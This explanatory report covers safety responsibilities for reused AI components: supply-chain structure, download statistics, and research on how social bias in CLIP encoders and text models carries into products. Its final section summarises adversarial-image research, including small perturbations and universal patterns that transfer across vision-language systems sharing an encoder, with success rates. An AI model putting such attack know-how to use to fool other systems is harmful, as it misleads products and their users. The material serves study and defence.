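# Safety responsibilities for reused pretrained components in AI systems

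## How AI products are built from reused parts

A pretrained component is a trained part of an AI system, or an associated tokenizer, that another organisation reuses in its own product. Common kinds are image encoders, tokenizers, embedding models and reward models. The component maker is the person or organisation that trains and releases the part, and the integrator is the organisation that builds it into a product. Upstream means closer to the making of a component, and downstream means closer to the finished product and its users. Reuse saves a great deal of money and work, but a bias or security flaw in one component can appear in many products whose builders did not help make the component.

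In the early years of machine learning, a single organisation, often a single researcher, collected the data, trained the model and tested it. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) traces how that work was split up. Open datasets such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, spared researchers the work of gathering their own. Transfer learning, the practice of adapting an existing model to a new task, then spared them much of the training. After 2022, general-purpose language models did the same for ordinary businesses. Hopkins and colleagues regard the split as healthy specialisation, as in any maturing industry, but add that it blurs who is responsible for what.

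### The parts of a hiring tool

Suppose a company sells a hiring tool that reads scanned résumés, ranks them against a job advertisement and answers applicants' questions in a chat window. The company could assemble most of this tool from components that other people trained. Hopkins and colleagues give the example of a similar product in which a text-recognition program passes its output to a text extractor, a model uses the extracted text to score candidates, and the hiring tool acts on the score.

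A scanned résumé is a picture, so the tool needs an image encoder. An encoder is a model that turns an image, text or sound into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that other models can use. Encoders are trained to give similar inputs similar embeddings. The image encoder turns the page from a grid of pixels into one or more embeddings, which a language model can use to write out the words on the page. Some of the most widely reused image encoders come from CLIP, a family of paired image and text encoders that OpenAI first released in 2021. OpenAI trained each pair to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings.

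Once the tool has text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, each of which may be a word, a piece of a word or a single character. The tokenizer then gives the language model a list of whole numbers, each identifying a token in a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary also includes reserved tokens that don't represent text. These mark structure in a conversation, such as where the applicant's turn begins, and the chat assistant relies on them to distinguish the company's instructions from the applicant's words.

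The ranking is the job of an embedding model, an encoder released for comparing, searching or ranking texts. A popular one is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) describes as a compact model based on BERT, Google's language model of 2018, with a licence that allows free reuse. According to OpenRouter (2025), a service that sells access to hosted models, it takes sentences or short paragraphs and returns 384 numbers for each. The limit is 512 tokens at a time, so the integrator has to cut a long résumé into pieces. The tool computes one embedding *a* for the advertisement and one embedding *b* for each résumé, and then compares their directions:

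similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The result is 1 when the two lists point the same way and falls as they diverge. The system ranks the résumés by this number. Nobody at the hiring company has written down what makes a candidate suitable. The order depends on how the embedding model learned to measure similarity in training, and its makers may never have tested that measure on résumés.

A reward model, which chat users don't see, takes a question and a candidate answer and outputs a single number that scores the answer by predicted human preference. Developers use it to train other models. To build one, they typically show people two answers to the same question, record which they prefer, and fit the scores *r* so that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A))). If the scores are equal, this probability is 50 per cent, and if A scores 2 points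 higher, it is about 88 per cent.

### Four routes from component to product

The simplest arrangement is to use a component's outputs as they are. Engineers call such a component frozen because its weights (the numbers that are set in training and determine its behaviour) stay unchanged when the integrator builds a product around it. The embedding model in the hiring tool would often be frozen. The integrator may still add something on top of it, such as a small classifier trained on past decisions to predict from the 384 numbers whether the company would interview a candidate. The classifier can learn to ignore some of what an embedding contains, but it cannot recover information the embedding model dropped. If two different résumés get the same embedding, everything that depends only on the embedding will treat them alike.

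Fine-tuning changes the component itself by continuing to train a pretrained model's weights on data for a particular use. To make the chat assistant, the integrator might fine-tune a base model (the pretrained language model from which another model is made) on transcripts of recruiters answering questions. This training may remove a fault in the base model, or the fault may survive because the transcripts don't cover it.

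*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier et al., 2026) lists several reuse methods that fall between using a model unchanged and training a new one from scratch. Adapters let a developer update a small share of the parameters while most of the original weights stay fixed. Merging combines the weights of several models into one. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to replicate a larger one's behaviour, so the behaviour can carry over even though the weights do not. A developer who says "we fine-tuned it" may therefore have changed the model slightly or extensively, and the difference matters when someone asks whether a known fault is still there.

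AI products also reuse conventions, though less visibly. A language model learns during training what each token number means, so it can interpret text only if the numbering stays the same afterwards. Ajibode and colleagues reproduce the configuration file of a small hobby chatbot built on Microsoft's DialoGPT-small. The file specifies a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, in which number 50,256 marks both the start and the end of a text. OpenAI chose those values for GPT-2 in 2019. An integrator can retrain such a chatbot on entirely new conversations and still keep the old vocabulary, including any poorly chosen entries.

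During training, the chat assistant produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The finished assistant can run without the reward model. An engineer who lists the files in the shipped hiring tool would find the image encoder, the embedding model and the tokenizers, but not the reward model, even though it shaped how the assistant talks to applicants.

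A component can reach an AI product by more than one route. Developers usually make a reward model by fine-tuning a base model, and the reward model inherits the base model's tokenizer. A fault in the base model could therefore reach a chat assistant through the reward model, even if the assistant is built on a different base model.

### The supply chain as a graph

Hopkins and colleagues describe an AI supply chain as a directed graph, G = (V, E), where V is a set of nodes and E is a set of arrows between them. Each node is a component, such as a model or a dataset, and an arrow from one node to another represents an operation that produces the second from the first. A node's parents are the nodes with an arrow directly to it. Its ancestors are all the nodes with a path of arrows leading to it. Suppose a developer trains a base model on a web dataset, and an integrator fine-tunes that model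 on recruiters' transcripts to produce a chat assistant. The base model and the transcripts are the assistant's parents, while the web dataset is an ancestor but not a parent.

Hopkins and colleagues analyze only models and datasets, but the definition of an arrow can easily be extended to tokenizers. The definition also covers the reward model, which is a parent of the chat assistant even though the shipped product doesn't include it.

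For a chain of working parts, they write the whole system as a composite function:

f(x) = h(x, f₁(x), …, fₙ(x))

Here x is the applicant's information, f₁ to fₙ are the parents' outputs and h is the last model, which turns them into a prediction. In a product with frozen parts, an engineer with access to them can read each intermediate result and see, for example, that the image encoder confused two scanned pages before the ranking began.

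With fine-tuning, there is no such intermediate result to inspect. Hopkins and colleagues contrast Lego bricks, which keep their shape and colour when joined, with a blended soup. Their formal test for soup is whether two different sets of operations along the chain could have produced a final component with the same behaviour. Suppose the fine-tuned assistant is curt with applicants who write imperfect English. The habit may have come from the base model or from the recruiters' transcripts, and the assistant's behaviour alone is not enough to tell which.

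A chain of frozen parts can also fail the test, because two different encoders followed by two different classifiers can give identical results. In practice, the cases differ in access to the original parts. Someone who has those parts and the final product can test the base model on the same messages, or fine-tune a different base model on the same transcripts, and compare the results. These experiments aren't possible with only the finished assistant. They provide much of the evidence on whether faults pass from reused parts to finished products. Researchers can run them with open components, and integrators could run them too but may not.

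Limited visibility and scattered control across the graph also affect responsibility. An integrator generally knows its component's parents and perhaps their parents, but little beyond, so it may miss that two of its components were trained on the same flawed dataset. Hopkins and colleagues also show that explanations lose accuracy as companies pass them along a chain. They define "dispersed control" as occurring when an upstream change has effects that no adjustment to the last component can reverse. Even a well-meant upstream choice, such as a fairness constraint, can limit what a fine-tuner can achieve. An integrator that calls a hosted model over the internet gets the provider's changes whether it wants them or not, while a downloaded copy stays the same, faults included, until the integrator replaces it.

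### How much reuse there is

Most open components are on Hugging Face, a platform where anyone can publish a model for others to download. Its *Models* page lists about 3.2 million models. However, Hugging Face (2026) reported in its spring review that the top 200 models, about 0.01 per cent of the total, accounted for 49.6 per cent of all downloads.

Small, old components rank high in download counts. Hugging Face's listings, which cover roughly the past month, show 260 million downloads for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, 48 million for a multilingual relative of it and 33 million for one large CLIP model whose files OpenAI last updated in September 2023. Friedman found in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that on 9 July 2026 all-MiniLM-L6-v2 accounted for 9.1 per cent of the downloads of the 3,000 most-downloaded models. The analyst firm theCUBE Research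 puts that model's downloads for the first seven months of 2026 at about 1.55 billion. It also notes that no model from 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded, and that only one of those 25 was also among the 25 with the most "likes". The components that attract public attention are mostly not the ones that developers already use in their products.

These figures count downloads, not products. Friedman explains that Hugging Face records a download when a computer requests certain files, and an automated system may request the same files thousands of times. AI World, a site that tracks the industry, points to a ranking in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) that counts each user once per model, which moves larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 towards the top. Downloads can also understate use, because a hosting service may download a model once and serve it to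 many applications. The download counts are good evidence that a few encoders are very widely used, but they are a poor guide to how many people faults in those encoders could affect.

The number of derivatives is a better measure of fine-tuning and other adaptation. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's summer review, reports 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen model family and 82,506 derived from Google's models. By the end of November, the Qwen figure had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the autumn review. Many of these models presumably also use their parent's tokenizer. It is often unclear how developers made them. Ajibode and colleagues studied 317,133 language models on Hugging Face and found that more than half of the entries for licence and method of reuse were blank. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs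 Toward Openness* argues that when makers release weights without data and code, their design decisions become everybody's defaults, and that those decisions matter more when reuse is concentrated.

For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started with 36 large model providers, ran Google searches on each for every month from November 2022, and used a language model to extract relationships between organisations from the pages they found. The resulting map draws on more than 13,000 documents and covers about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 excluding those that appear fewer than three times. When they checked 50 relationships by hand, 45 were right in every respect, one had the wrong status and four had sources they could no longer check. The map can show chains of more than one step, such as ByteDance's access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft.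 It also shows that links are concentrated in the part that concerns AI models, where the most connected tenth of 1,204 companies hold about 85 per cent of them.

But the map charts organisations rather than components, so Google is one node however many encoders it releases. An arrow from Google to a customer does not show whether the customer froze a component, fine-tuned it or only rented access. Cen and colleagues relied on public documents, mainly in English, so private deals are missing. They acknowledge that coverage is densest around the large providers where they began their search. The hiring company would probably not appear, since it could download a free embedding model without a contract or a press release. Hugging Face's figures identify components but not the products built with them. Neither source shows component makers which products contain their work, or applicants which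 components processed their résumés.

With reuse on this scale, finding a fault in a shared component raises the questions of what passes downstream and by which route, and whether the component's maker, the integrator, or both should deal with it.

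## Social bias in CLIP image encoders

Developers use CLIP's encoders in two ways. An image search engine can compare CLIP's embeddings directly, with no further training. A chat assistant that answers questions about photographs usually passes the image encoder's output through newly trained layers into a language model. Researchers have documented many social biases in CLIP itself. *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier findings that CLIP associates images of young people with criminality and matches photographs of female astronauts more closely with "a smiling housewife" than with "an astronaut".

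It is less clear whether such associations reach the finished product. Intrinsic bias is bias in a component before anyone adapts it, and downstream bias is bias in the behaviour of the system built on it. Bias transfer means that intrinsic bias causes downstream bias, but most of the evidence on it only shows correlations, and the studies differ in what they correlate.

### Measuring bias in an encoder

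Suppose a user searches a collection of faces, half men and half women, for "a photo of a smart person". CLIP's text encoder turns the phrase into an embedding, and the search engine returns the k faces whose embeddings are most similar to it. Engineers call this zero-shot use because nobody has trained the model on the task. The phrase doesn't mention gender, so a large gender imbalance in the results must come from the encoders or from some other difference between the photographs.

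MaxSkew@k, which Geyik and colleagues devised in 2019 for work on LinkedIn's candidate search, expresses the imbalance as one number:

MaxSkew@k = maxₐ ln(fₐ / f′ₐ)

Here fₐ is group a's share of the top k results, and f′ₐ is its expected share, usually its share of the whole collection. If men make up 70 per cent of the top results against an expected 50 per cent, their skew is ln(0.7/0.5), or about 0.34. Women's skew is ln(0.3/0.5), or about −0.51. MaxSkew is the larger of the two, 0.34. A value of 0 means every group has its expected share. With two equal groups, the highest possible value is ln 2, about 0.69, reached when all the results show one group. Researchers usually average the score over many descriptions.

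The example is close to CLIP's real behaviour. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang et al., 2026) searched 10,954 labelled face photographs from the FairFace dataset and examined the top 1,000 results for each description. For one common CLIP model, the average gender skew was 0.335 for descriptions of occupations, 0.219 for adjectives and 0.198 for activities.

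MaxSkew measures the size of an imbalance but not its direction, so a search that returned 70 per cent women would also score 0.34. The score depends only on the most over-represented group. If a search excluded one of ten equal groups and divided the results evenly among the other nine, it would score only ln(10/9), about 0.11.

Ramos and colleagues distinguish this kind of skew from a gap in accuracy. They measure the gap by using CLIP to retrieve captions for photographs of people and recording, for each group, how often the correct caption is among the top five. They then scale these rates to add up to 1 and calculate their KL divergence from an equal split, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The divergence is 0 when the rates are equal, and would be about 0.004 if the rate were 60 per cent for photographs of women and 50 per cent for photographs of men.

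A third method, the embedding association test, adapts the implicit association tests that psychologists use on people. It needs no search. For each image or word w, the researcher takes its average similarity to a set A of pleasant items and subtracts its average similarity to a set B of unpleasant ones:

s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

The effect size d is the average of s for one social group minus the average for another, divided by the standard deviation of s over both groups. A d of 1 means the groups' averages are one standard deviation apart.

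All of these scores depend on the test photographs. Ramos and colleagues ranked 29 CLIP models by gender bias on a large collection of photographs of people, and then again on clusters of similar photographs within it. They compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The overall ranking correlated at 0.59 with the ranking on watermarked photographs, but at −0.01 with the ranking on sports photographs and −0.12 with the ranking on photographs of guitars. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest on guitars. A published bias score is therefore of limited use to an integrator whose images look different from the test photographs.

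### Training data and model size

*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of where CLIP's intrinsic bias comes from. It applied 26 association tests to 131 CLIP models, trained on 26 datasets using 55 architectures. Some tests compared social groups by race, gender or age, and others compared flowers with insects, or musical instruments with weapons, as a baseline. In about 79 per cent of the 3,406 results, the association ran in the same direction as the one psychologists have documented in people.

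A regression then separated the effects of training data, architecture, model size and dataset size. Only the choice of training data had a statistically significant effect. The regression compared models with those trained on Conceptual 12M, a dataset whose makers replaced people's names with a generic "person" token. Effect sizes were 0.333 higher for models trained on the LAION datasets and 0.351 higher for those trained on OpenAI's original data. The largest difference, 0.608, was for the DFN datasets, for which a neural network selects high-quality images and captions from the web. However, the regression pools all 26 tests, so part of the DFN figure may reflect stronger associations about flowers and weapons rather than about people.

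The "downstream performance" in the paper's title means accuracy on 35 image tasks, not downstream bias. Ghate and colleagues report many correlations between bias and accuracy in the range of 0.3 to 0.8, but the strong ones are for flowers and instruments. For race, the only significant correlation was 0.35, in tests that used images alone. For gender, the significant correlations were −0.51 and −0.27, so in more accurate models the association with pleasantness shifted from women towards men. The study does not show that more accurate encoders are generally more biased about people.

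*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) examines whether larger encoders are fairer, testing 194 publicly available models in zero-shot use. The first test uses CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and asks models to tell blonde hair from other hair. Few of the blonde people in it are men, and a model may use gender as a shortcut. The score is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of hair colour and gender the model handles worst, typically blonde men. The second test, UrbanCars, uses pictures of cars pasted onto backgrounds and beside objects that may suggest the wrong type of car, so it does not measure social bias.

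The correlation between a model's size and its score was 0.68 on ImageNet, which measures general accuracy, 0.48 on CelebA and 0.05 on UrbanCars. Much of the CelebA correlation probably comes from the better data and design that large models tend to have. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger model averaged 2.6 percentage points higher on ImageNet but 0.6 points lower on CelebA, where it did worse in 16 of 26 comparisons.

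Training data made more difference, but not consistently. Among models trained on roughly two billion images, those that used a filtered dataset called DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7 per cent on UrbanCars, a benchmark of car images, against 54.1 per cent for those that used unfiltered web data. This gap of about 25 points is the paper's main figure for the benefit of curation. On CelebA, which contains photographs of faces, the averages were 78.0 and 77.7 per cent.

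The larger DFN dataset produced the best average on CelebA, 86.2 per cent, although the DFN family had the strongest associations in the tests by Ghate and colleagues. An encoder can recognise blonde men reliably and still place some groups' faces closer to unpleasant words, so an integrator who chooses an encoder using only one of these measures may get one that does poorly on the other.

### Products that use the embedding directly

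The simplest way to build a product from a pretrained encoder is to freeze it and use it for zero-shot search. In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) tested whether intrinsic bias predicts the results of such searches. They used two of OpenAI's CLIP models and BLIP-2, a similar model from Salesforce, and studied six groups: Asian, Black and White men and women.

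In one experiment, the researchers took 1,000 face images from each group and calculated how much closer each face was to 25 very positive words than to 25 very negative ones. They then used the model to retrieve 500 words for each face from a list of about 20,000 that people had rated for pleasantness, and averaged the ratings. Faces closer to the negative words tended to retrieve less pleasant words, with an average correlation of 0.81. When the researchers used written group labels to retrieve images, the average correlation was 0.78. Two further experiments started from pleasant and unpleasant images or words and recorded which groups they retrieved, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.78. The average over all 114 analyses, including baseline tests that don't measure bias, was 0.83, plus or minus 0.10. The average for the four bias experiments alone was about the same.

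On a standardised scale, Black women had the most negative associations (−1.43), followed by Black men (−1.31). White men and women were both near 0.45, and Asian women had the most positive associations (1.21).

A high correlation is partly built into this design. The measure of intrinsic bias and the search both use cosine similarity in the same embedding space, so a face that lies near unpleasant words will tend to retrieve them. Ghate and colleagues reply that the relationship is not trivial because its strength varied between groups. When BLIP-2 retrieved images by label, for instance, the correlation ranged from 0.51 for Asian men to 0.86 for White women. They also accept that their correlations do not fully establish causation. The overlap between the measure and the search still matters to an integrator, because a zero-shot search has no later step that could correct the association.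 The same is true of other products that rank by raw similarity, such as résumé ranking.

An and colleagues come closer to showing causation, because they altered the embeddings and measured the effect. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a longer list of numbers, only a few of them active at a time. They found the entries that responded to one gender and not the other, set them to zero and rebuilt the embedding. Doing this to the image encoder reduced the occupation skew from 0.335 to 0.215, and doing it to the text encoder reduced the skew to 0.162. Some of CLIP's skew in search therefore depends on its text encoder, which many products built on CLIP leave out.

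### Products that adapt the embedding

Ramos and colleagues tested one of the most common designs of this kind. Their 29 models all belong to a research suite that Cherti and colleagues described in 2023. They chose ten with accuracies between 60 and 65 per cent. These ten differed in bias but had similar general ability, so a difference in downstream bias could not simply reflect a better encoder.

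They joined each encoder to Phi-3, a small language model from Microsoft, through a connector. The connector is a two-layer network that converts the encoder's output into numbers the language model can use. They froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the connector, first on about 558,000 captioned images and then on questions and answers about images. All ten systems received the same training.

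The researchers then measured downstream bias in two tasks, answering questions about photographs and writing captions for them. Some measures compared performance between groups, and others assessed how far the system's answers or captions tracked a person's gender or skin tone beyond the pattern already in the data. For each social attribute, the researchers correlated the intrinsic measures with the downstream measures across the ten systems, giving 28 correlations.

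The strongest of the 28 correlations was 0.61, with a p-value of 0.06. If there were no real relationship, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about 6 per cent of the time. None of the 28 reached the usual threshold of 0.05. The strongest correlation also compared imperfectly matched measures, bias about ethnicity in the encoder and bias about skin tone in the finished system. The direction of a gap did not carry over reliably either, since an encoder that did better on lighter-skinned people could end up in a system that did better on darker-skinned people.

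Ramos and colleagues explain the result by convergence. For each model, they calculated the similarity of every pair of test images, which shows how the model arranges the images relative to one another. The average similarity between two models' arrangements was 0.940 for the original encoders and 0.994 after the trained connectors. In their view, the frozen language model draws all ten encoders into the same arrangement, which makes intrinsic bias "largely irrelevant" to downstream bias.

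### How much the null result shows

Ten models are a very small sample for estimating a correlation. With ten, a correlation must be about 0.63 or higher to be statistically significant. By the standard approximation, a true correlation of 0.5 would have only about a 31 per cent chance of reaching significance. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would take about 29 models, the size of the full suite. The 95 per cent confidence interval around the correlation of 0.61 runs from about −0.03 to 0.90, so the result is compatible with anything from no relationship to a very strong one.

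None of the 28 tests was significant, though about nine should have been if the true correlation were 0.5 in every test. Strong transfer on every measure therefore looks unlikely, although the evidence is weaker because the tests all use the same ten models and so are not independent. Moderate transfer remains possible, as does strong transfer on one or two measures.

The choice of encoders also limits the test. According to Ghate and colleagues, the whole suite was trained on subsets of one LAION dataset. The ten encoders therefore share a dataset family, which was the best predictor of intrinsic bias in the study of 131 models. Ramos and colleagues selected encoders with a spread of bias scores, but including encoders trained on DFN or Conceptual 12M might have widened that spread.

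Even with more encoders, a correlation across them would depend only on how they differ, so it could miss the effect of a bias they all share. Suppose all ten encoders had a skew towards men of between 0.30 and 0.34, and all ten finished systems were about five percentage points more accurate on photographs of men. If the small differences between encoders were unrelated to the small differences between systems, the correlation would be zero, even though every encoder favoured men and might have passed that bias on. The evidence of convergence does not rule this out either, since ten systems can become alike and all be biased. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that, for this design, swapping one of these encoders for another probably makes little difference to downstream bias.

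Finished systems appear to share some biases. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, gave four open models images of workers whose gender was not visible. The models had different image encoders and connectors. In open descriptions, three of them almost never mentioned gender. When the prompt demanded a guess, all four labelled the hairdressers male in 88 to 97 per cent of images, although women hold 92 per cent of hairdressing jobs in the United States. The four models barely differ in this default to male, so a correlation across them would give almost no evidence of where it came from.

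The default need not come from the image encoder. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also measured, layer by layer, whether the models' internal representation of each image was closer to male or female words. For some occupations, such as babysitter, the representation leaned female but the answer was "male". Male associations grew stronger towards the final layers, while female associations peaked partway through and then faded. This fits the view of Ramos and colleagues that later parts of a system can override what the encoder supplies, though here the later layers seem to have added a bias.

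### Why the two results are compatible

The retrieval study and the connector study used the image encoder's output differently. In zero-shot search, the result depends on the cosine similarity between the image embedding and the text embedding. In the systems that Ramos and colleagues built, a connector transforms the output of the encoder's second-to-last layer and passes it to a language model, which uses it and the question to produce an answer. Training can make the connector weaken some image features and strengthen others. The encoder is frozen in both cases, so knowing that a component is frozen is not enough to predict whether its bias will reach the user.

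The second formula omits the text encoder ψ because Phi-3 replaces it. But Ramos and colleagues measured intrinsic bias with MaxSkew and caption retrieval, which both score CLIP's two encoders together. Some of the bias they measured may therefore have come from the text encoder, which the finished system doesn't use. This could produce a weak correlation even if the image encoder passed on all of its own bias.

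The two groups also compared different things. Ghate and colleagues asked whether, within one model, the faces with worse associations get worse results. Ramos and colleagues asked whether the more biased of two encoders makes for a more biased product. Faces with worse associations can get worse results within a model even if the more biased encoder does not make for a more biased product.

Removing bias from one part of a system helps to locate it, and the location seems to vary. In *Freeze and Reveal* (2025), debiasing CLIP's image encoder alone eliminated the gender gap on one test and nearly eliminated it on another. In PaliGemma2, which combines an image encoder with a language model, the text side was the main source of the bias. An and colleagues applied their method to InternVL2, which also combines the two, and compared how often it answered "yes" to the same questions about photographs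 of men and of women. The share of questions with a significant difference fell by 40 to 50 per cent. Information about gender in the encoded features can evidently still affect answers after a developer has adapted the encoder.

*Melange* (2026), a benchmark of 23 models that handle both images and text, offers weaker evidence in the same direction. Within each model family, the bias categories ranked in the same order at every model size. Fairness scores were typically best on race and religion and worst on age and appearance. *Melange* attributes this pattern to the family's image encoder and alignment procedure, but both can differ between families, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

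None of these experiments tracks a bias through the training of a product. A direct test would be to debias an image encoder, train one connector on the original and another on the debiased version, and compare the two finished systems.

### Bias transfer in text models

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) ran a test of that kind on text in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They called the idea they tested the "bias transfer hypothesis". They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, for two tasks: predicting which of 28 occupations a person had from an online biography, using more than 400,000 biographies, and flagging toxic comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Before fine-tuning, they altered the model by adding random noise to its word embeddings, using an algorithm to remove bias from them, or skipping pretraining altogether.

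These changes barely altered the biography classifier, although they should have if intrinsic bias caused downstream bias. However much debiasing the researchers applied, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to identify a surgeon correctly if the surgeon's pronoun was "he" rather than "she". Even without pretraining, its gender gaps across occupations correlated at 0.93 with those of the pretrained version. The toxicity classifier changed slightly more, but its largest biases, such as the one against the word "gay", did not shrink.

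In the unaltered model, intrinsic and downstream bias correlated at 0.43 for biographies and 0.59 for toxicity. Steed and colleagues attribute most of this correlation to cultural patterns shared by the web text used in pretraining and the biographies used in fine-tuning, so the two biases can correlate without one causing the other. In their regression, a 10 per cent rise in the share of "she" biographies within an occupation went with a 6.5 per cent rise in the ratio of women's to men's accuracy, while a large cut in intrinsic bias went with a change of only 0.5 per cent in that ratio.

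Pretraining still mattered when the researchers deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term from the fine-tuning data. The pretrained model kept almost the same pattern of bias, with a correlation of 0.93, and the pattern disappeared only in a model without pretraining (0.09). The researchers suspect that RoBERTa had already learned from the web that people often use "gay" as an insult. If an integrator removes a topic from its own data, the base model's associations may therefore determine how the finished model treats that topic. Ramos and colleagues cite a similar finding for images from Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in which pretraining bias affected the finished model only when the fine-tuning data was scarce or itself biased.

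Many integrators now write instructions for a language model instead of fine-tuning it, so no new training overwrites what the model learned in pretraining. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Bias after Prompting*, using four models from the Llama, Mistral and Falcon families. Each test sentence contained two occupations and a pronoun, and the model had to choose which person the pronoun referred to. For each occupation, the researchers subtracted the rate at which the model chose it when the pronoun was female from the rate when the pronoun was male. They did this first with the model's raw next-word predictions and then with written instructions.

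Across 40 occupations, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model. In a separate question-answering test, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality. Using the same measure before and after avoids a mismatch that may have hidden transfer in earlier studies, but it also makes a high correlation easier to obtain. Sivakumar and colleagues make no causal claim.

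These correlations measure the pattern of bias rather than its size. Prompting reduced the average bias of Llama 3 70B from about 22 to about 10 per cent, but the same occupations stayed at the two extremes. Prompts written to remove bias gave uneven results. The most successful published method cut the average for Llama 3 8B from about 27 per cent to under 6 and lowered the correlation to 0.69, but the correlation stayed above 0.9 for Mistral and Falcon.

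The same study suggests that fine-tuning does not always remove earlier bias. Sivakumar and colleagues compared the base versions of Mistral and Falcon with the versions their makers had fine-tuned to follow instructions, and found that the patterns of occupational bias had correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. These results probably differ from RoBERTa's because of the training data. RoBERTa was trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of the exact decision it would later make, whereas general instruction data may contain very few examples that bear on which occupation a pronoun refers to.

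## Manipulated images that fool many products sharing an encoder

Whether CLIP's social biases reach a finished product depends heavily on what the integrator adds after the encoder. One security weakness in the same encoder reaches products more reliably. An attacker can make small changes to a photograph that move its embedding far from where it should be, and a product that works only from the embedding has no other information about the picture. This weakness arises in ordinary training, without anyone planting a backdoor.

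### How a small change reaches the output

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model err. A digital photograph stores three numbers for each pixel (red, green and blue), each from 0 to 255, and researchers usually limit how far each number may move. Under a bound of 12/255, a red value of 100 can become anything from 88 to 112. For an image x and its altered version z, the rule is:

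‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The left side is the largest change to any single colour value, and ε is the bound. The rule does not limit how many pixels change. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) call changes of 2/255 completely imperceptible and say that a user paying close attention could notice changes of 4/255. A bound of 12/255 allows changes three times as large as 4/255.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Grounding-Driven Attack* that an attacker who has only a public encoder must meet two conditions to change a chat assistant's answer. The perturbation must shift the embedding in the product's own encoder, and the shift must persist through the connector and the language model. If the product uses an unchanged copy of the public encoder, the first condition holds automatically.

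The shift that a manipulated image causes in the encoder's output often survives the connector too. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) compared ordinary and manipulated versions of the same images in LLaVA, an open system that joins CLIP's image encoder to a language model. After the connector, the average cosine similarity between the two versions was only 0.53, compared with about 0.95 in the most robust system they built. The connectors that Ramos and colleagues trained made different encoders' treatment of ordinary photographs nearly identical, but training on ordinary photographs does little to teach a connector to undo shifts that those photographs don't contain. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes between 76.8 and 81.5 per cent of the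 vulnerability of the three driving models it studied to the image encoder.

Schlarmann and colleagues tested whether photographs manipulated to fool one system would also fool another that shares its encoder, and most of the damage carried over. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, another open system, use the same frozen CLIP encoder but have different connectors and language models. The researchers perturbed photographs by at most 4/255 to spoil one system's captions, then gave the same photographs to the other. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people. LLaVA scored 115.5 on ordinary photographs, 25.5 on photographs manipulated to fool OpenFlamingo, and 3.1 on photographs manipulated to fool LLaVA itself. OpenFlamingo's score fell from 79.7 on ordinary photographs to 8.3 on those manipulated to fool LLaVA.

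### One perturbation for many systems

Those attacks used a new perturbation for each photograph. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) looked for a single pattern that would work on any photograph and on encoders they had not used to make it. They developed the pattern on up to 64 public CLIP encoders and tested it on nine others, within a perturbation bound of 12/255. Five of the nine came from OpenAI, and the rest were variants trained by other groups.

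The researchers define the success rate as the relative drop in a system's score:

success rate = (score on ordinary images − score on altered images) / score on ordinary images

If a system scores 80 on ordinary images and 60 on altered ones, it has lost a quarter of its score, so the rate is 25 per cent. This is not the share of images that fool the system, because a caption can lose part of its score without being entirely wrong.

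The rate for zero-shot classification averaged 75.6 per cent over the nine encoders and eight datasets. It ranged from 57.1 per cent on STL10, which has ten object categories, to 97.8 per cent on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. The rate was 71.8 per cent for finding the right caption for an image and 65.8 per cent for finding the right image for a caption. The best earlier method averaged 51.6 per cent on classification.

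Huang and colleagues then applied the pattern to four complete systems, all open research models from 2023. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, for the version they developed on 64 encoders. The first two datasets test captions, and the last two test answers to questions about images.

| System | Image encoder | COCO | Flickr30k | OK-VQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | OpenAI CLIP | 53.3 | 46.8 | 28.3 | 41.7 |
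| LLaVA-7B | OpenAI CLIP | 29.6 | 24.7 | 31.5 | 40.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP | 28.6 | 25.7 | 17.6 | 4.0 |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 64.1 | 52.8 | 53.7 | 67.3 |

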